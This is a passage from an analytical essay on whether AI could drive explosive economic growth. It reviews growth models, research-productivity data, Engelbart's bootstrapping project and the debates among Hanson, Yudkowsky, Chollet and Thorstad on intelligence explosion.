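The yearly gain has changed over time, however. On the scale where productivity in 1890 is 1, the gain was about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950, and it has stayed near that level since. Philippon finds earlier changes in the late 1600s and early 1800s. Productivity therefore follows a series of straight lines, with a steeper one after each break. The growth rate jumps at a break and then gradually declines, so an average over several breaks can look fairly constant. This resembles Hanson's growth modes, except that growth slows between breaks. The model doesn't explain the breaks, so its prediction that growth rates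 will approach zero assumes there will be no more.

The problem that Bloom and colleagues found remains even if growth is additive. If the yearly gain has stayed about the same since 1950 while research effort has multiplied, the gain per researcher has fallen in absolute terms as well. Jones and colleagues agree that their model does not solve this puzzle. The growth of science also did not speed up measured productivity growth. At Bornmann's average rate, the stock of publications would have grown 18-fold between 1947 and 2019, while US productivity rose less than threefold.

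### Gordon's stagnation argument and Mokyr's reply

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique, because many of its inventions could happen only once. Once running water has spared a household from carrying buckets, no later improvement to the taps can save as much work. Gordon also expects inequality, weaker gains in education, an ageing population and debt to hold back incomes. By his figures, US total factor productivity grew by 1.03% a year between 1994 and 2004 and by 0.4% a year in the following decade.

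The economic historian Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, replies that advances in science make harder inventions possible. He emphasises that technology also helps science, mainly through better instruments. Microscopes and improved laboratory methods made the germ theory of disease possible. X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a molecule, contributed to the discovery of DNA's structure and to 29 other Nobel-winning projects. Practical machines can also lead scientists to new questions, as when Sadi Carnot began his work on thermodynamics after watching a steam engine.

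He expects computers and lasers to have similar effects. Computers can find patterns in data sets too large for people to analyze and simulate processes whose equations nobody can solve directly. Lasers can cool tiny samples, identify chemicals and detect gravitational waves. Their value for research may appear years later in a different industry, so this year's productivity figures can't include it.

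These examples are good evidence that tools help people discover things they otherwise couldn't, but not that this help is growing faster than the difficulty of new discoveries. Mokyr chose successful instruments, and his list doesn't measure the effort that went into using them. He finds the evidence that this feedback will run into diminishing returns unpersuasive so far, but thinks the question will probably remain unresolved.

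Mokyr's other argument is that output statistics, which economists designed for a "wheat-and-steel economy", miss much of the gain. Many digital services are free, and statisticians struggle to measure improvements in medical care. Suppose a utility replaces a coal plant that makes electricity for 15 cents per kilowatt-hour with a wind farm that makes it for 15.5 cents. Measured productivity falls by about 3%, even though the wind farm avoids the coal plant's damage to the climate. Mokyr also thinks the statistics overstated past growth, because nobody subtracted the cost of pollution.

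Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the missed gains have grown over time. Gordon cites studies that found no such increase. Mokyr answers that industries with hard-to-measure output now make up more of the economy. Health care, for example, rose from 13.1% of US output in 1995 to 17.1% in 2014. If statisticians miss improvements in health care worth 2% a year, this shift hides only about 0.08 percentage points more annual growth than before. The slowdown in Gordon's figures is 0.63 points, so health care alone would explain little of it. Unmeasured gains from new products and free services could explain more, but they would have to be much larger to show that growth has recently accelerated.

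### What rising effort means for compounding

Engineers use computers to design better chips, so chips should be a favourable case for tools that improve tools. Yet chip density kept doubling on schedule only because the industry put much more effort into each successive doubling. If the number of researchers had stayed fixed while research productivity fell as it did, growth would have slowed. Better tools helped, but not enough to sustain exponential growth by themselves, let alone accelerate it.

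Progress can still lead to more progress indirectly, by bringing in more investment, as in Kurzweil's account of computing, or by increasing the population, as in Kremer's account of earlier history. Growth models use an equation to describe when such a feedback loop speeds up.

Research effort cannot keep growing fast enough to sustain growth indefinitely if people have to supply it. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply that research effort must rise by a little over 5% a year, doubling about every 13 years, to keep growth constant. The US population grows by about 0.7% a year. If 1% of workers did research today and their share rose fast enough to make up the difference, every worker would be a researcher in about a century. Growth would slow well before then unless researchers elsewhere made up the shortfall, research productivity stopped falling, or machines did much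 of the work.

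## Growth models and the conditions for an explosion

Machines can make up for a shortage of researchers only if they add research effort faster than discoveries get harder. Growth models turn this into a condition on a few numbers. They start from an idea production function, which gives the rate of new technology from the research effort and the existing stock of technology:

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·L^λ

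A is the level of technology, measured so that doubling it doubles what the same workers and equipment produce. dA/dt is how much A rises in a year, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much additional researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by less if λ is lower, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

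The exponent φ determines how existing technology affects further progress. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes φ as combining two opposite effects. Better tools make researchers more productive ("standing on shoulders"), which raises φ, while the easy discoveries run out ("fishing out"), which lowers it.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

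growth rate of A = δ·L^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

Each time A rises by 1%, research effort has to rise by about (1 − φ)% to keep technology growing at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues' US data imply a φ of −2.1, so the required rise is about 3.1%. At that value, if the number of researchers stayed fixed, each doubling of technology would take 8.6 times as long as the one before. Better tools alone could make growth accelerate with a fixed number of researchers only if φ were above 1. Every other route to acceleration requires more research effort.

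L has to include everyone whose ideas an economy can use. As the economist Charles Jones pointed out, Belgium's growth doesn't come mainly from ideas that Belgians invented. So the fact that small countries often grow as fast as large ones doesn't count against the equation.

### When population follows technology

In Kremer's Malthusian economy, population N rises until income per person is back at subsistence. If m is the share of production that depends on land, N^m then rises in proportion to A, so technology that is 1% better supports about 1/m% more people. If a constant share of them do research, L rises in proportion to N. Replacing L with N and A with N^m in the growth rate gives a population that grows at a rate proportional to N^B, with

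B = λ − (1 − φ)·m

Kremer's simplest model sets φ and λ to 1, which makes B equal to 1 whatever land's share is. With φ at −2.1 and land's share at one-third, B is almost zero. A 1% improvement in technology then supports 3% more researchers, but the next 1% takes 3.1% more research, so growth stays nearly exponential. If φ is still −2.1 but land's share is one-tenth, the same improvement supports 10% more researchers and B is about 0.7. With that land share, B stays above zero until φ falls to −9.

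Roodman finds the same threshold of −9 in a model that also includes capital and skills. Research in his model uses output instead of researchers' time, so he recalculates φ from Bloom and colleagues' data and gets −3.0, which is still far above the threshold.

Kremer considered one-third a high estimate of land's share and based it on contracts between landowners and sharecroppers. But in the English wage data that Bouscasse and colleagues used, a 1% larger population lowered wages by about 0.7%, which implies an m of 0.7. With today's φ, B would then be about −1.2. Population growth would have slowed as the population rose. Discoveries may have been easier in the past, though. Jones chose a φ of 0.5 for a 2001 model of the last several thousand years because it fitted best, and this gives a B of 0.65 even if m is 0.7. That is close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output.

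A positive B also depends on the assumption that research effort works as a power of population. In a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee, which Roodman summarises, technology grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of population, so growth accelerates but never reaches a finite-time singularity.

### When population grows independently

Now suppose that the number of researchers grows at a rate n, whatever happens to technology. Technology can grow steadily only if research effort rises exactly as fast as discoveries get harder, so that λ·n equals (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Therefore

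growth rate of A = λ·n ÷ (1 − φ)

With n at 1%, λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, technology grows by about 0.3% a year in the long run. If it starts out growing faster, difficulty rises faster than effort and growth slows to that rate; if it starts out slower, growth speeds up to it. The process doesn't explode, because better technology no longer brings in more researchers. If n falls to zero, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate approaches zero.

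Technology has grown faster than 0.3% a year because research effort has grown much faster than population. Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. That is about 4% a year, enough for technology to grow by about 1.3% a year. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Jones that the growing share of people in research accounts for 58% of US growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither the share of people in research nor the level of education can rise forever. In another projection from a model of this kind, income per person grows by an average of only 0.45% a year until 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth.

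### The demographic transition

The change from the Malthusian case to the independent one could explain why acceleration stopped. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, some of whom had new ideas. During the demographic transition, the shift to low death and birth rates, fertility in the developed countries fell from about 1880 even as incomes rose. Extra output now made people richer and better educated but no longer more numerous. Roodman notes that average fertility worldwide fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

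In two economic models, population growth and technology first reinforce each other and later stop doing so. In Jones's 2001 model, people have more children as they escape poverty, but fewer once they become rich enough. In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Fewer births slow the growth of technology, and slower growth raises the birth rate again, which keeps economic growth near a steady rate.

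A rival explanation is that discoveries became harder to make. Davidson tested this by changing φ from Jones's 0.5 to about −2 in several models. He concluded that with either value, growth accelerates if population follows output and not otherwise, so he considers the demographic transition the crucial factor. But this result depends on land's share, m. If m is one-third, the change in φ lowers B from 0.8 to about zero, which would have ended the acceleration even if people had kept having large families. His conclusion is safer for a modern economy, where land matters little, and he accepts that the cause remains uncertain.

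The steady growth of US incomes is hard to explain on this account, because US population growth has fallen by about three-quarters since the 1820s. Davidson replies that other changes made up for the decline, as a growing share of people went into research, more countries reached the technological frontier, and women and people of colour gained access to jobs that employers had denied them. This is plausible, but with so many offsetting changes, the historical record is not a very strict test of the model.

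### Why steady growth needs something from outside

Roodman finds that steady growth is very unusual when every input depends on output. In his model, people use output to produce more technology, capital, skills and population. Under plausible assumptions, the economy either decays or explodes. Steady growth becomes possible if at least one input, such as population, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output.

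Models without such an input need exact parameter values. With a fixed number of researchers, for example, φ must equal 1. Davidson sees no reason why better tools and harder discoveries should balance so precisely. The economist Robert Solow said of a similar model that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck.

If φ were slightly above or below 1, though, the effect on growth would take a long time to show. If technology starts growing at 2% a year and the number of researchers is fixed, a φ of 0.9 lowers growth to 1.7% after a century. A φ of 1.1 raises it to 2.5% over the same period and leads to a finite-time singularity only after 500 years. A century of fairly steady growth therefore doesn't require φ to be exactly 1. But estimates for the whole economy put φ so far below 1 that growing research effort explains the steadiness much better than a φ near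 1 does.

Some economists look for a mechanism that maintains the balance. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, research would make growth explode if new firms didn't keep entering the market and spreading the research more thinly. Davidson doubts this model, partly because it implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity. He still gives about a 25% chance that income per person in the leading countries will keep growing at about 2% a year until 2100, even if population growth slows. Peretto's mechanism might be real, another existing model might work, or economists might have missed the true cause of steady growth.

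### Combining existing inventions

The idea production function treats technology as one quantity. Some researchers instead count inventions and assume that new ones are combinations of old ones. The theory of the adjacent possible (TAP), which comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, concerns everything that is one step away from what already exists. Its equation is

M(next) = M + a₁·C(M,1) + a₂·C(M,2) + a₃·C(M,3) + …

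M is the number of existing items, C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and aᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yields something new. Going from ten items to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, and the number of combinations of any size from 1,023 to more than a million.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) show in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* how this leads to hyperbolic growth. If only pairs matter and time runs continuously, M grows at a rate proportional to M², so B is 1. If combinations of every size matter, M grows at a rate proportional to an exponential function of M and also becomes infinite at a finite date.

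That date exists only because the continuous version allows infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the process moves in separate steps, M remains finite at every date, but it can still grow extremely fast. If people start with 10 items and one combination in a thousand succeeds at each step, they have about 11 items after one step, 13 after two, 22 after three and 3,900 after four. After the fifth step, the number of items has over a thousand digits.

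No group of inventors could try that many combinations, and the equation leaves out the work of trying them. Once there are more promising combinations than people can test, progress depends on the number of testers, much as research effort limits progress in the idea production function.

Bellina and colleagues fitted versions of the equation to Modis's and Panov's milestone lists, world population and output, and US patents. They counted pairs for population and combinations of every size for the milestones. They object to other researchers treating the population and milestone curves as the result of one process. Korotayev's best argument for the milestone lists relied on the resemblance between those curves. But if each billion people produced milestones at a constant rate, the milestone curve would have the same shape as the population curve, so the two could still have a common cause.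 A good fit is also weak evidence for the combination theory when researchers choose which combinations count for each series.

Patents are the most direct test, because each one carries codes for the technologies it combines. The number of patents grew only exponentially. The number of different codes grew roughly linearly until about 1980, and patents rose exponentially with the number of codes. Combination may well explain why a given set of components yields so many patents. But growth accelerates only if inventions also make new components arrive faster, and the patent record shows no sign of that.

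### When machines do the research

People can buy or copy machines in a way that they can't with researchers. Suppose that machines can do every job, and that output is

Y = A·K^(1−m)

where K is the number of machines and m is now the share of production that depends on anything nobody can add to, such as land or raw materials. Output per machine is A ÷ K^m. If owners reinvest a constant share of output, the stock of machines grows at a rate proportional to output per machine. Technology that is 1% better therefore allows the stock to grow by about 1/m% before its growth rate falls back to where it was. Those machines supply λ/m% more research effort, and the next 1% of technology requires (1 − φ)% more. Growth accelerates if

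λ ÷ m > 1 − φ

This is the Malthusian condition for a positive B, with machines in place of people. The table applies the same comparison to each case with φ at −2.1, so in every row the next 1% improvement in technology requires 3.1% more research effort. The last column assumes no input grows independently.

| Who does the work | Extra research effort after a 1% improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
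| Fixed number of people | 0% | slows |
| Malthusian population, land's share one-third | 3% | almost steady |
| Malthusian population, land's share one-tenth | 10% | accelerates |
| People and machines, capital's share 40% | 0.7% | slows |
| Machines do all research, but people limit production | 1% | slows |
| Machines do everything, fixed inputs one-tenth | 10% | accelerates |

The row with a 40% capital share is closest to the present economy. Better technology already helps to pay for more research equipment, but the effect is less than a quarter of what acceleration would need. Davidson calculates that capital's share would have to pass about 75% in both production and research. He gives this threshold limited weight because it disappears in more flexible models, where the usual condition is that enough machinery, perhaps a very large amount, could completely replace any worker.

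The most surprising row is the one where people still limit production. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones considered this case in a 2017 paper that Davidson discusses. Even though machines do all the research, 1% better technology raises output by only 1%, which is enough for only 1% more research machines. Growth accelerates only if φ is above zero. AI that replaced every scientist could therefore fail to cause an explosion if people were still essential for making goods.

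Davidson still expects an explosion in that case. Growth would rise for a time while machines took over the research, and the machines could then work out how to automate production. He also notes that φ is much higher in some fields than in the whole economy. For computer hardware it is about 0.8, so a 1% improvement makes the next one only 0.2% harder, and estimates for AI software are similar. If progress in these fields made machines cheap enough, the number of artificial researchers could grow faster than other discoveries got harder. The first argument, that automated research would soon lead to automated production, seems stronger, but it assumes that a lack of ideas is the main obstacle to automating physical work.

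### Tasks that resist automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones also explain why a century of automation hasn't raised growth rates. In their model, every task is essential, and improving one can't make up indefinitely for doing another badly. As machines make some products cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Farming once dominated the economy, but its productivity rose so much that further gains now barely affect total growth.

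If machines produce 90% of the economy's output by value and increase their production by 40% a year, while output from tasks that only people can do grows by 1%, total growth is about 36%. Growth falls to about 20% when automated products make up half of total spending, and to about 5% when they make up a tenth. A few tasks that only people can do would therefore end the explosion but not prevent it. How long it lasted would depend on how quickly the prices of automated products fell and how important the remaining tasks were.

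Growth could accelerate for longer if machines took over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, such as half in the first year, 60% in the second and 75% in the third. The model assumes that people can move easily to the jobs that remain, so it probably overstates the gains from automation. But in it, new kinds of task can only reduce output, so it is a poor guide to technologies that create new industries.

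Some tasks may resist automation because customers want a person to do them, as with carers, athletes or priests. Davidson doubts that this could hold back growth worldwide, because a single group without the preference could grow explosively on its own. For the preference to prevent explosive growth in the model, the share of income spent on automated tasks would also have to shrink towards zero, including spending on weapons and control over resources. He thinks it unlikely that every country would give up so much relative power.

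### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion. In his model, machines can replace workers, and technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model. Output comes to depend almost entirely on machines, whose productivity keeps rising. The growth rate then rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date.

Such a change should affect productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital well before total growth reached 30% a year. Nordhaus ran seven tests on US data. According to Davidson, five gave no sign of an approaching explosion. The other two showed trends consistent with one, but so slow that extending them put the explosion around 2100. Data on information technology alone were slightly more favourable to an explosion but still didn't suggest one within a few decades.

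The data end in 2014, so these results don't cover AI's effects since then. They are evidence against the idea that ordinary computers were already pushing the economy towards an explosion. Davidson took them as a reason to expect no explosion before 2040 but hardly changed his view of the period after 2050.

Economy-wide tests also react late, because a fast-growing sector barely affects the total while it is small. Davidson cites a forecast that the market for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would grow by an average of 42% a year between 2017 and 2023. Many small sectors grow this fast for a while and never affect the whole economy, but this one should be taken more seriously because AI might be able to do a large share of all work.

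### Scarce inputs and physical limits

Physical limits must eventually stop the acceleration, but Davidson notes that growth could still be fast afterwards. Suppose technology reached a physical ceiling at which each machine produced output worth twice its cost every year. If machines needed no scarce inputs and owners reinvested a fifth of output, the stock of machines would grow by 40% a year before wear and tear.

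Scarce inputs are a more serious obstacle. The derivation for machines assumes that fixed inputs account for the same share of production however many machines there are. If machines multiplied while energy and materials did not, the share of those inputs would probably rise. With λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, acceleration stops once their share reaches about a third. It could stop sooner if no amount of machinery could replace some essential material.

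A model that Hanson published in 2001, separately from his work on growth modes, shows that growth could still rise a great deal first. The model includes a fixed input and assumes that computer productivity doubles every two years. Economic growth in the model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year when computers take over all human work.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also suggest that one essential task could reach a physical limit and hold back everything else. Davidson answers that no such task has permanently stopped productivity growth, although the economy contains a vast number of tasks. That is some evidence that people find ways around such limits, but a much larger economy could reach limits that today's economy is nowhere near.

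Other obstacles include regulation, slow physical experiments, the time needed to extract and transport materials, and people's limited ability to adjust. Davidson replies that the incentives to remove them would be huge and that one willing country would be enough. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, some businesses grow by 30% a year, and bacteria can double in ten minutes. These examples show that no general law rules out fast growth, but China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and a growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy. Davidson thinks there is a less than one-half chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

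### Davidson's forecast

Davidson counts growth in gross world product as explosive above 30% a year, the top of Open Philanthropy's range. In 2021, he gave a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause such growth by 2100, and a probability of more than one-third that explosive growth would follow if it did. Multiplying these gives his headline figure of more than 10%. An appendix to the same work puts the probability at about 30%. This is consistent with the headline figure, which is a lower bound, but the gap shows how loosely the models constrain the answer.

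The forecast rests mostly on AI rather than on the historical curve. Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043. Starting from the actual growth rate of recent decades, which is well below what the model predicts, delayed the date by about 40 years. He also thinks nobody should rely on such a curve while population doesn't rise with output, because the feedback loop between the two produced the curve.

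Economists who answered a survey on growth until 2100 were far more cautious. On average, they forecast that income per person would grow 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. The survey mentioned twentieth-century growth but not earlier acceleration or advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. They may therefore have been forecasting growth in a world without a new source of researchers. Davidson largely agrees with them about such a world, where he thinks growth will most likely slow as the number of researchers rises less quickly.

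## Whether earlier self-improving tools are a guide to future ones

Davidson's forecast depends on machines taking over research entirely, which has never happened. But people have used tools to make better tools for millennia, and some have tried to do it deliberately. Sceptics take this record as evidence that such feedback loops don't lead to runaway growth. Others think it shows only what happens when an ordinary human brain is part of the loop.

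### Engelbart's plan

The best-known deliberate attempt to build self-improving tools began with *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). Engelbart argued that people solve complex problems with the help of artefacts, language, methods and training, and that researchers should redesign all four together because a change in one can make changes in the others worthwhile. For example, he imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied any passage the writer swept it over. Writers could then put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them. This would make it practical to keep more elaborate files and, in time, to plan their work in more complex ways.

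Doug Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones. He chose to improve computer programming first because better programmers could build a better system. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he also wanted the developers to be the first to use their own tools for serious work. He called this bootstrapping. In *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry* (1999), he recalled that feeding new abilities back into the work of improvement had "looked like a sure winner".

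Douglas Engelbart divided an organisation's work into three activities. A is its ordinary work, B improves A, and C, as the Doug Engelbart Institute explains, improves B's ability to improve A. If B makes A 5% more productive every year, A's productivity grows exponentially. If C keeps raising that rate, to 6% and then 7%, A's productivity grows faster than exponentially.

Engelbart planned to make people more effective through better tools and methods, not by raising their native intelligence, which he thought was unlikely to be what limited them. He thought the gains could be comparable to those in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. In a fictional part of the 1962 report, a character claims that three people using the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it. That number is invented, and Engelbart recommended experiments to measure any gains.

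### What his laboratory built

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and the US Air Force paid for the 1962 study, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*. More funding followed, and in the mid-1960s Engelbart's laboratory at SRI developed NLS, an interactive computer system that used a mouse. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals.

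Engelbart's team used its own system to develop that system further. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999) describes how the developers kept a shared, constantly updated store of knowledge about their tools. Ruilifson, a former team member, recalled that the system had 512 single-keystroke commands, which people who used it 12 to 14 hours a day knew by heart. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

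Engelbart called himself a poor organiser and said that others had made the laboratory work. Rulifson thought that engineers could build gadgets faster than people could absorb them, and that nobody had an equally disciplined way to improve people's methods. If he was right, the intended loop was missing the half that improved people's methods. Because the laboratory lost its funding, it is also unclear whether the loop would have faded anyway or grown stronger with another twenty years of support.

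### Hanson's UberTool

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the growth modes, used Engelbart as a test case in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He observes that tools can help to improve one another in a circle. If the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set may improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon fade, and he counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

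Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools that rapidly improve one another. It would keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thinks Engelbart came closest to a real UberTool. Engelbart understood early on how well computer tools could improve one another and led a skilled team for years, though he never claimed that it could take over the world.

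The team displaced almost nobody. In Hanson's judgement, its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because an effective tool also needs thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users. He asks why a small team of AIs should do any better.

Yudkowsky largely agrees about Engelbart. Suppose better tools make a team 50% more productive, and this leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%. A team of 50 can now do the work of about 83 people. If the rest of the industry employs 50,000, the team is still far too small to outpace it. The team also depends on the industry for most of its progress. If it makes only 1% of the improvements it uses, working 50% faster speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%.

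The two disagree about whether an AI project would face the same limit. Yudkowsky thinks it might not, because an AI could do more and more of the intellectual work that Engelbart needed a whole industry to do.

### The argument from the unchanged human brain

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, with k as the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. His simplest example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If a programmer runs one on its own code and it becomes 20% faster, it can search for more speed-ups in the same time and reach 24%, then 24.8%, but never more than 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the last, so k is 0.2. The table shows what the same initial gain would lead to at other values of k, with all gains measured against the original speed.

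| k | First three gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20%, 4%, 0.8% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20%, 10%, 5% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20%, 18%, 16.2% | 200% |
| 1 | 20%, 20%, 20% | unlimited |

Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's k was far below 1 because Engelbart's tools helped with the visible part of thinking and left most of the work to the brain. The time a writer spends retyping drafts is much easier to see than how the writer comes up with a good argument. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of work his tools could ease, a promised gain of 20% would have been only 2%.

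Hanson found it implausible that modern computers make office workers only about 10% more productive than they were in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the gain may well be larger for many tasks, but that only the part that goes into making better tools counts towards k. He doubted that computer science would be far behind today if nobody had invented the mouse. Yudkowsky's distinction is right, but neither of them measured how much of the gain goes into making better tools.

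Yudkowsky argued more broadly that past progress was not recursive, because it never gave people a better-designed brain. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could install the method in itself and think better about the next improvement. Hanson answered that many earlier innovations also opened up new things for people to improve, yet growth rates rarely changed. He saw no reason to call a process recursive only when it alters the mind's architecture.

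A program called Eurisko showed that a closed loop of self-improvement is not enough to produce a runaway. Douglas Lenat built it in about 1980 to search for useful rules of thumb, and it could rewrite those rules, including the ones it used to find new rules. It helped him win a national tournament of a space-battle game, but its self-improvements soon petered out, even though Lenat stepped in to remove bad rules. Yudkowsky considers Eurisko's loop more closed than anything in human history and blames its failure on a lack of insight. He thinks runaway self-improvement requires both a closed loop and enough ability to make good use of it.

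He thinks that brain design shows no sign of rapidly diminishing returns. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and its evolution did not slow drastically as it approached the human level. But this evidence comes only from the lineage that led to us, where conditions may have favoured intelligence for a time, and some of the gain came from bigger brains rather than better design.

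He also expects a self-improving AI either to stall or to explode, because anything in between would need a very precise law of diminishing returns. That is true of a loop that runs entirely on its own output, but a loop with a k below 1 can grow steadily for a long time if people keep adding effort from outside, as the chip industry did by employing more and more researchers. An AI project that depended on new factories, money and human staff could also grow steadily.

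### The whole industry as the self-improving tool

Some readers of the exchange thought Hanson and Yudkowsky were wrong to call Engelbart's project a failure. They thought the tool he imagined already exists in the form of the whole computer industry and its users. Nobody could arrange billions of transistors on a chip without the previous generation of computers. One reader concluded that the intelligence explosion had already begun.

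Yudkowsky accepts that computer mice "did take over the world", but as part of ordinary economic growth. He would reserve "foom", his term for a runaway, to describe growth that is very fast relative to the observer. Another reader objected that, by this definition, a runaway would always seem to be still ahead to anyone who was part of it.

Earlier tools have helped people build better ones, but the chip industry's rising research effort shows that this feedback loop is weak and that people have had to compensate by doing more research.

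### Science as a self-improving system

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, regards the scientific community as the best precedent for a machine that improves itself without limit. He reviews half a century of programs meant to keep learning and finds that they all stalled. Those that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a fixed area, and the more general ones relied on programmers to add knowledge. Animals and individual people also reach a ceiling, since people have limited memories, grow old and get stuck in their ways. But when one scientist is stuck, another can try a different approach, and Hall sees no upper bound on what the community can learn.

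Hall argues that if machines could match human scientists, a community of them could improve itself as science has. But he expects this to take longer than many people imagine, because one machine of average ability wouldn't be enough. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software might run a thousand times as fast for the same price and read a book in a second, though there could still be a limit to what it could learn. Hall also expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers instead of programmers. That expectation now looks wrong, as AI systems learned to program long before they could do most other jobs.

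The AI researcher François Chollet used the same precedent to reach the opposite conclusion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human company do not invent these for themselves. On this view a better brain would make only a limited difference, because civilisation as a whole, not any single mind, creates new technology.

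Chollet's main example of a self-improving system is science. Its discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make more discoveries. Yet he judges that progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been roughly linear, even though the number of researchers has grown enormously. As a field advances, its remaining problems get harder, newcomers need longer training, and researchers find it harder to keep up with one another.

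Hall describes scientific progress as exponential and Chollet as linear, partly because they measure it differently. The stock of papers has grown exponentially, while US productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts since 1950. Chollet offers no common unit for progress in physics and mathematics, so his description of those fields as linear is an impression. Studies of research productivity give good support to his weaker claim that much more effort has not brought proportionally faster progress.

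Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had argued that no intelligence is truly general, because a mind suits a particular body and surroundings. A human brain, for example, might not survive long in an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is regular enough for one kind of mind to do well at very different tasks, since brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers got people to the Moon. He accepted that people need a culture to learn from, but argued that the brain matters too, because a chimpanzee who grows up among people doesn't become a scientist.

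He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days, and without studying any human games, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a system always needs an accumulated culture to reach a high level. It is weaker evidence about science, because a program can play millions of games of Go and learn the exact result of each almost at once, while a biologist may wait months for an ambiguous result.

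Yudkowsky's argument against Hanson still applies to the slow progress of science. Scientists acquired better instruments and more colleagues, but their brains stayed the same. They can't pool their brains into one larger mind, and Chollet lists the time they spend on coordination as one of the obstacles. Machines that shared knowledge directly would spend less time coordinating, but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

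In 2025 Chollet co-founded Ndea, a laboratory trying to build AI that can speed up scientific progress. This is compatible with his earlier argument, since AI could make science much faster without setting off runaway acceleration.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He says that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not provided it.

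Several of his reasons also appear in growth models, including harder discoveries, bottlenecks and physical limits. He adds that large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, playing strength grew roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it would increase less than proportionally with added hardware.

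Part of his case is against the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion, which assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor is nearly eleven times as intelligent as the original. If the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, all the improvements together add only about 21%. The first step is the same in both cases, so a machine improving itself once is very little evidence of how far the process will go.

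In Davidson's growth models, rising difficulty doesn't necessarily stop an explosion. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software lets the same computers run 1% more artificial researchers. Self-improvement then speeds up if each 1% improvement makes the next one less than 1% harder, and Davidson's estimates for software meet that condition. The argument doesn't provide the strong evidence Thorstad demands, because it relies on rough estimates and assumes that extra researchers don't get in each other's way.

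### The premise that decides the dispute

The case for setting the historical record aside has four premises:

1. In earlier loops, tools improved people's work but left their brains essentially unchanged.
2. The unchanged brain was the main reason those loops did not run away.
3. AI can do the brain's part of the work and improve its own ability to do it.
4. Once it does, no other part of the loop will hold progress back.

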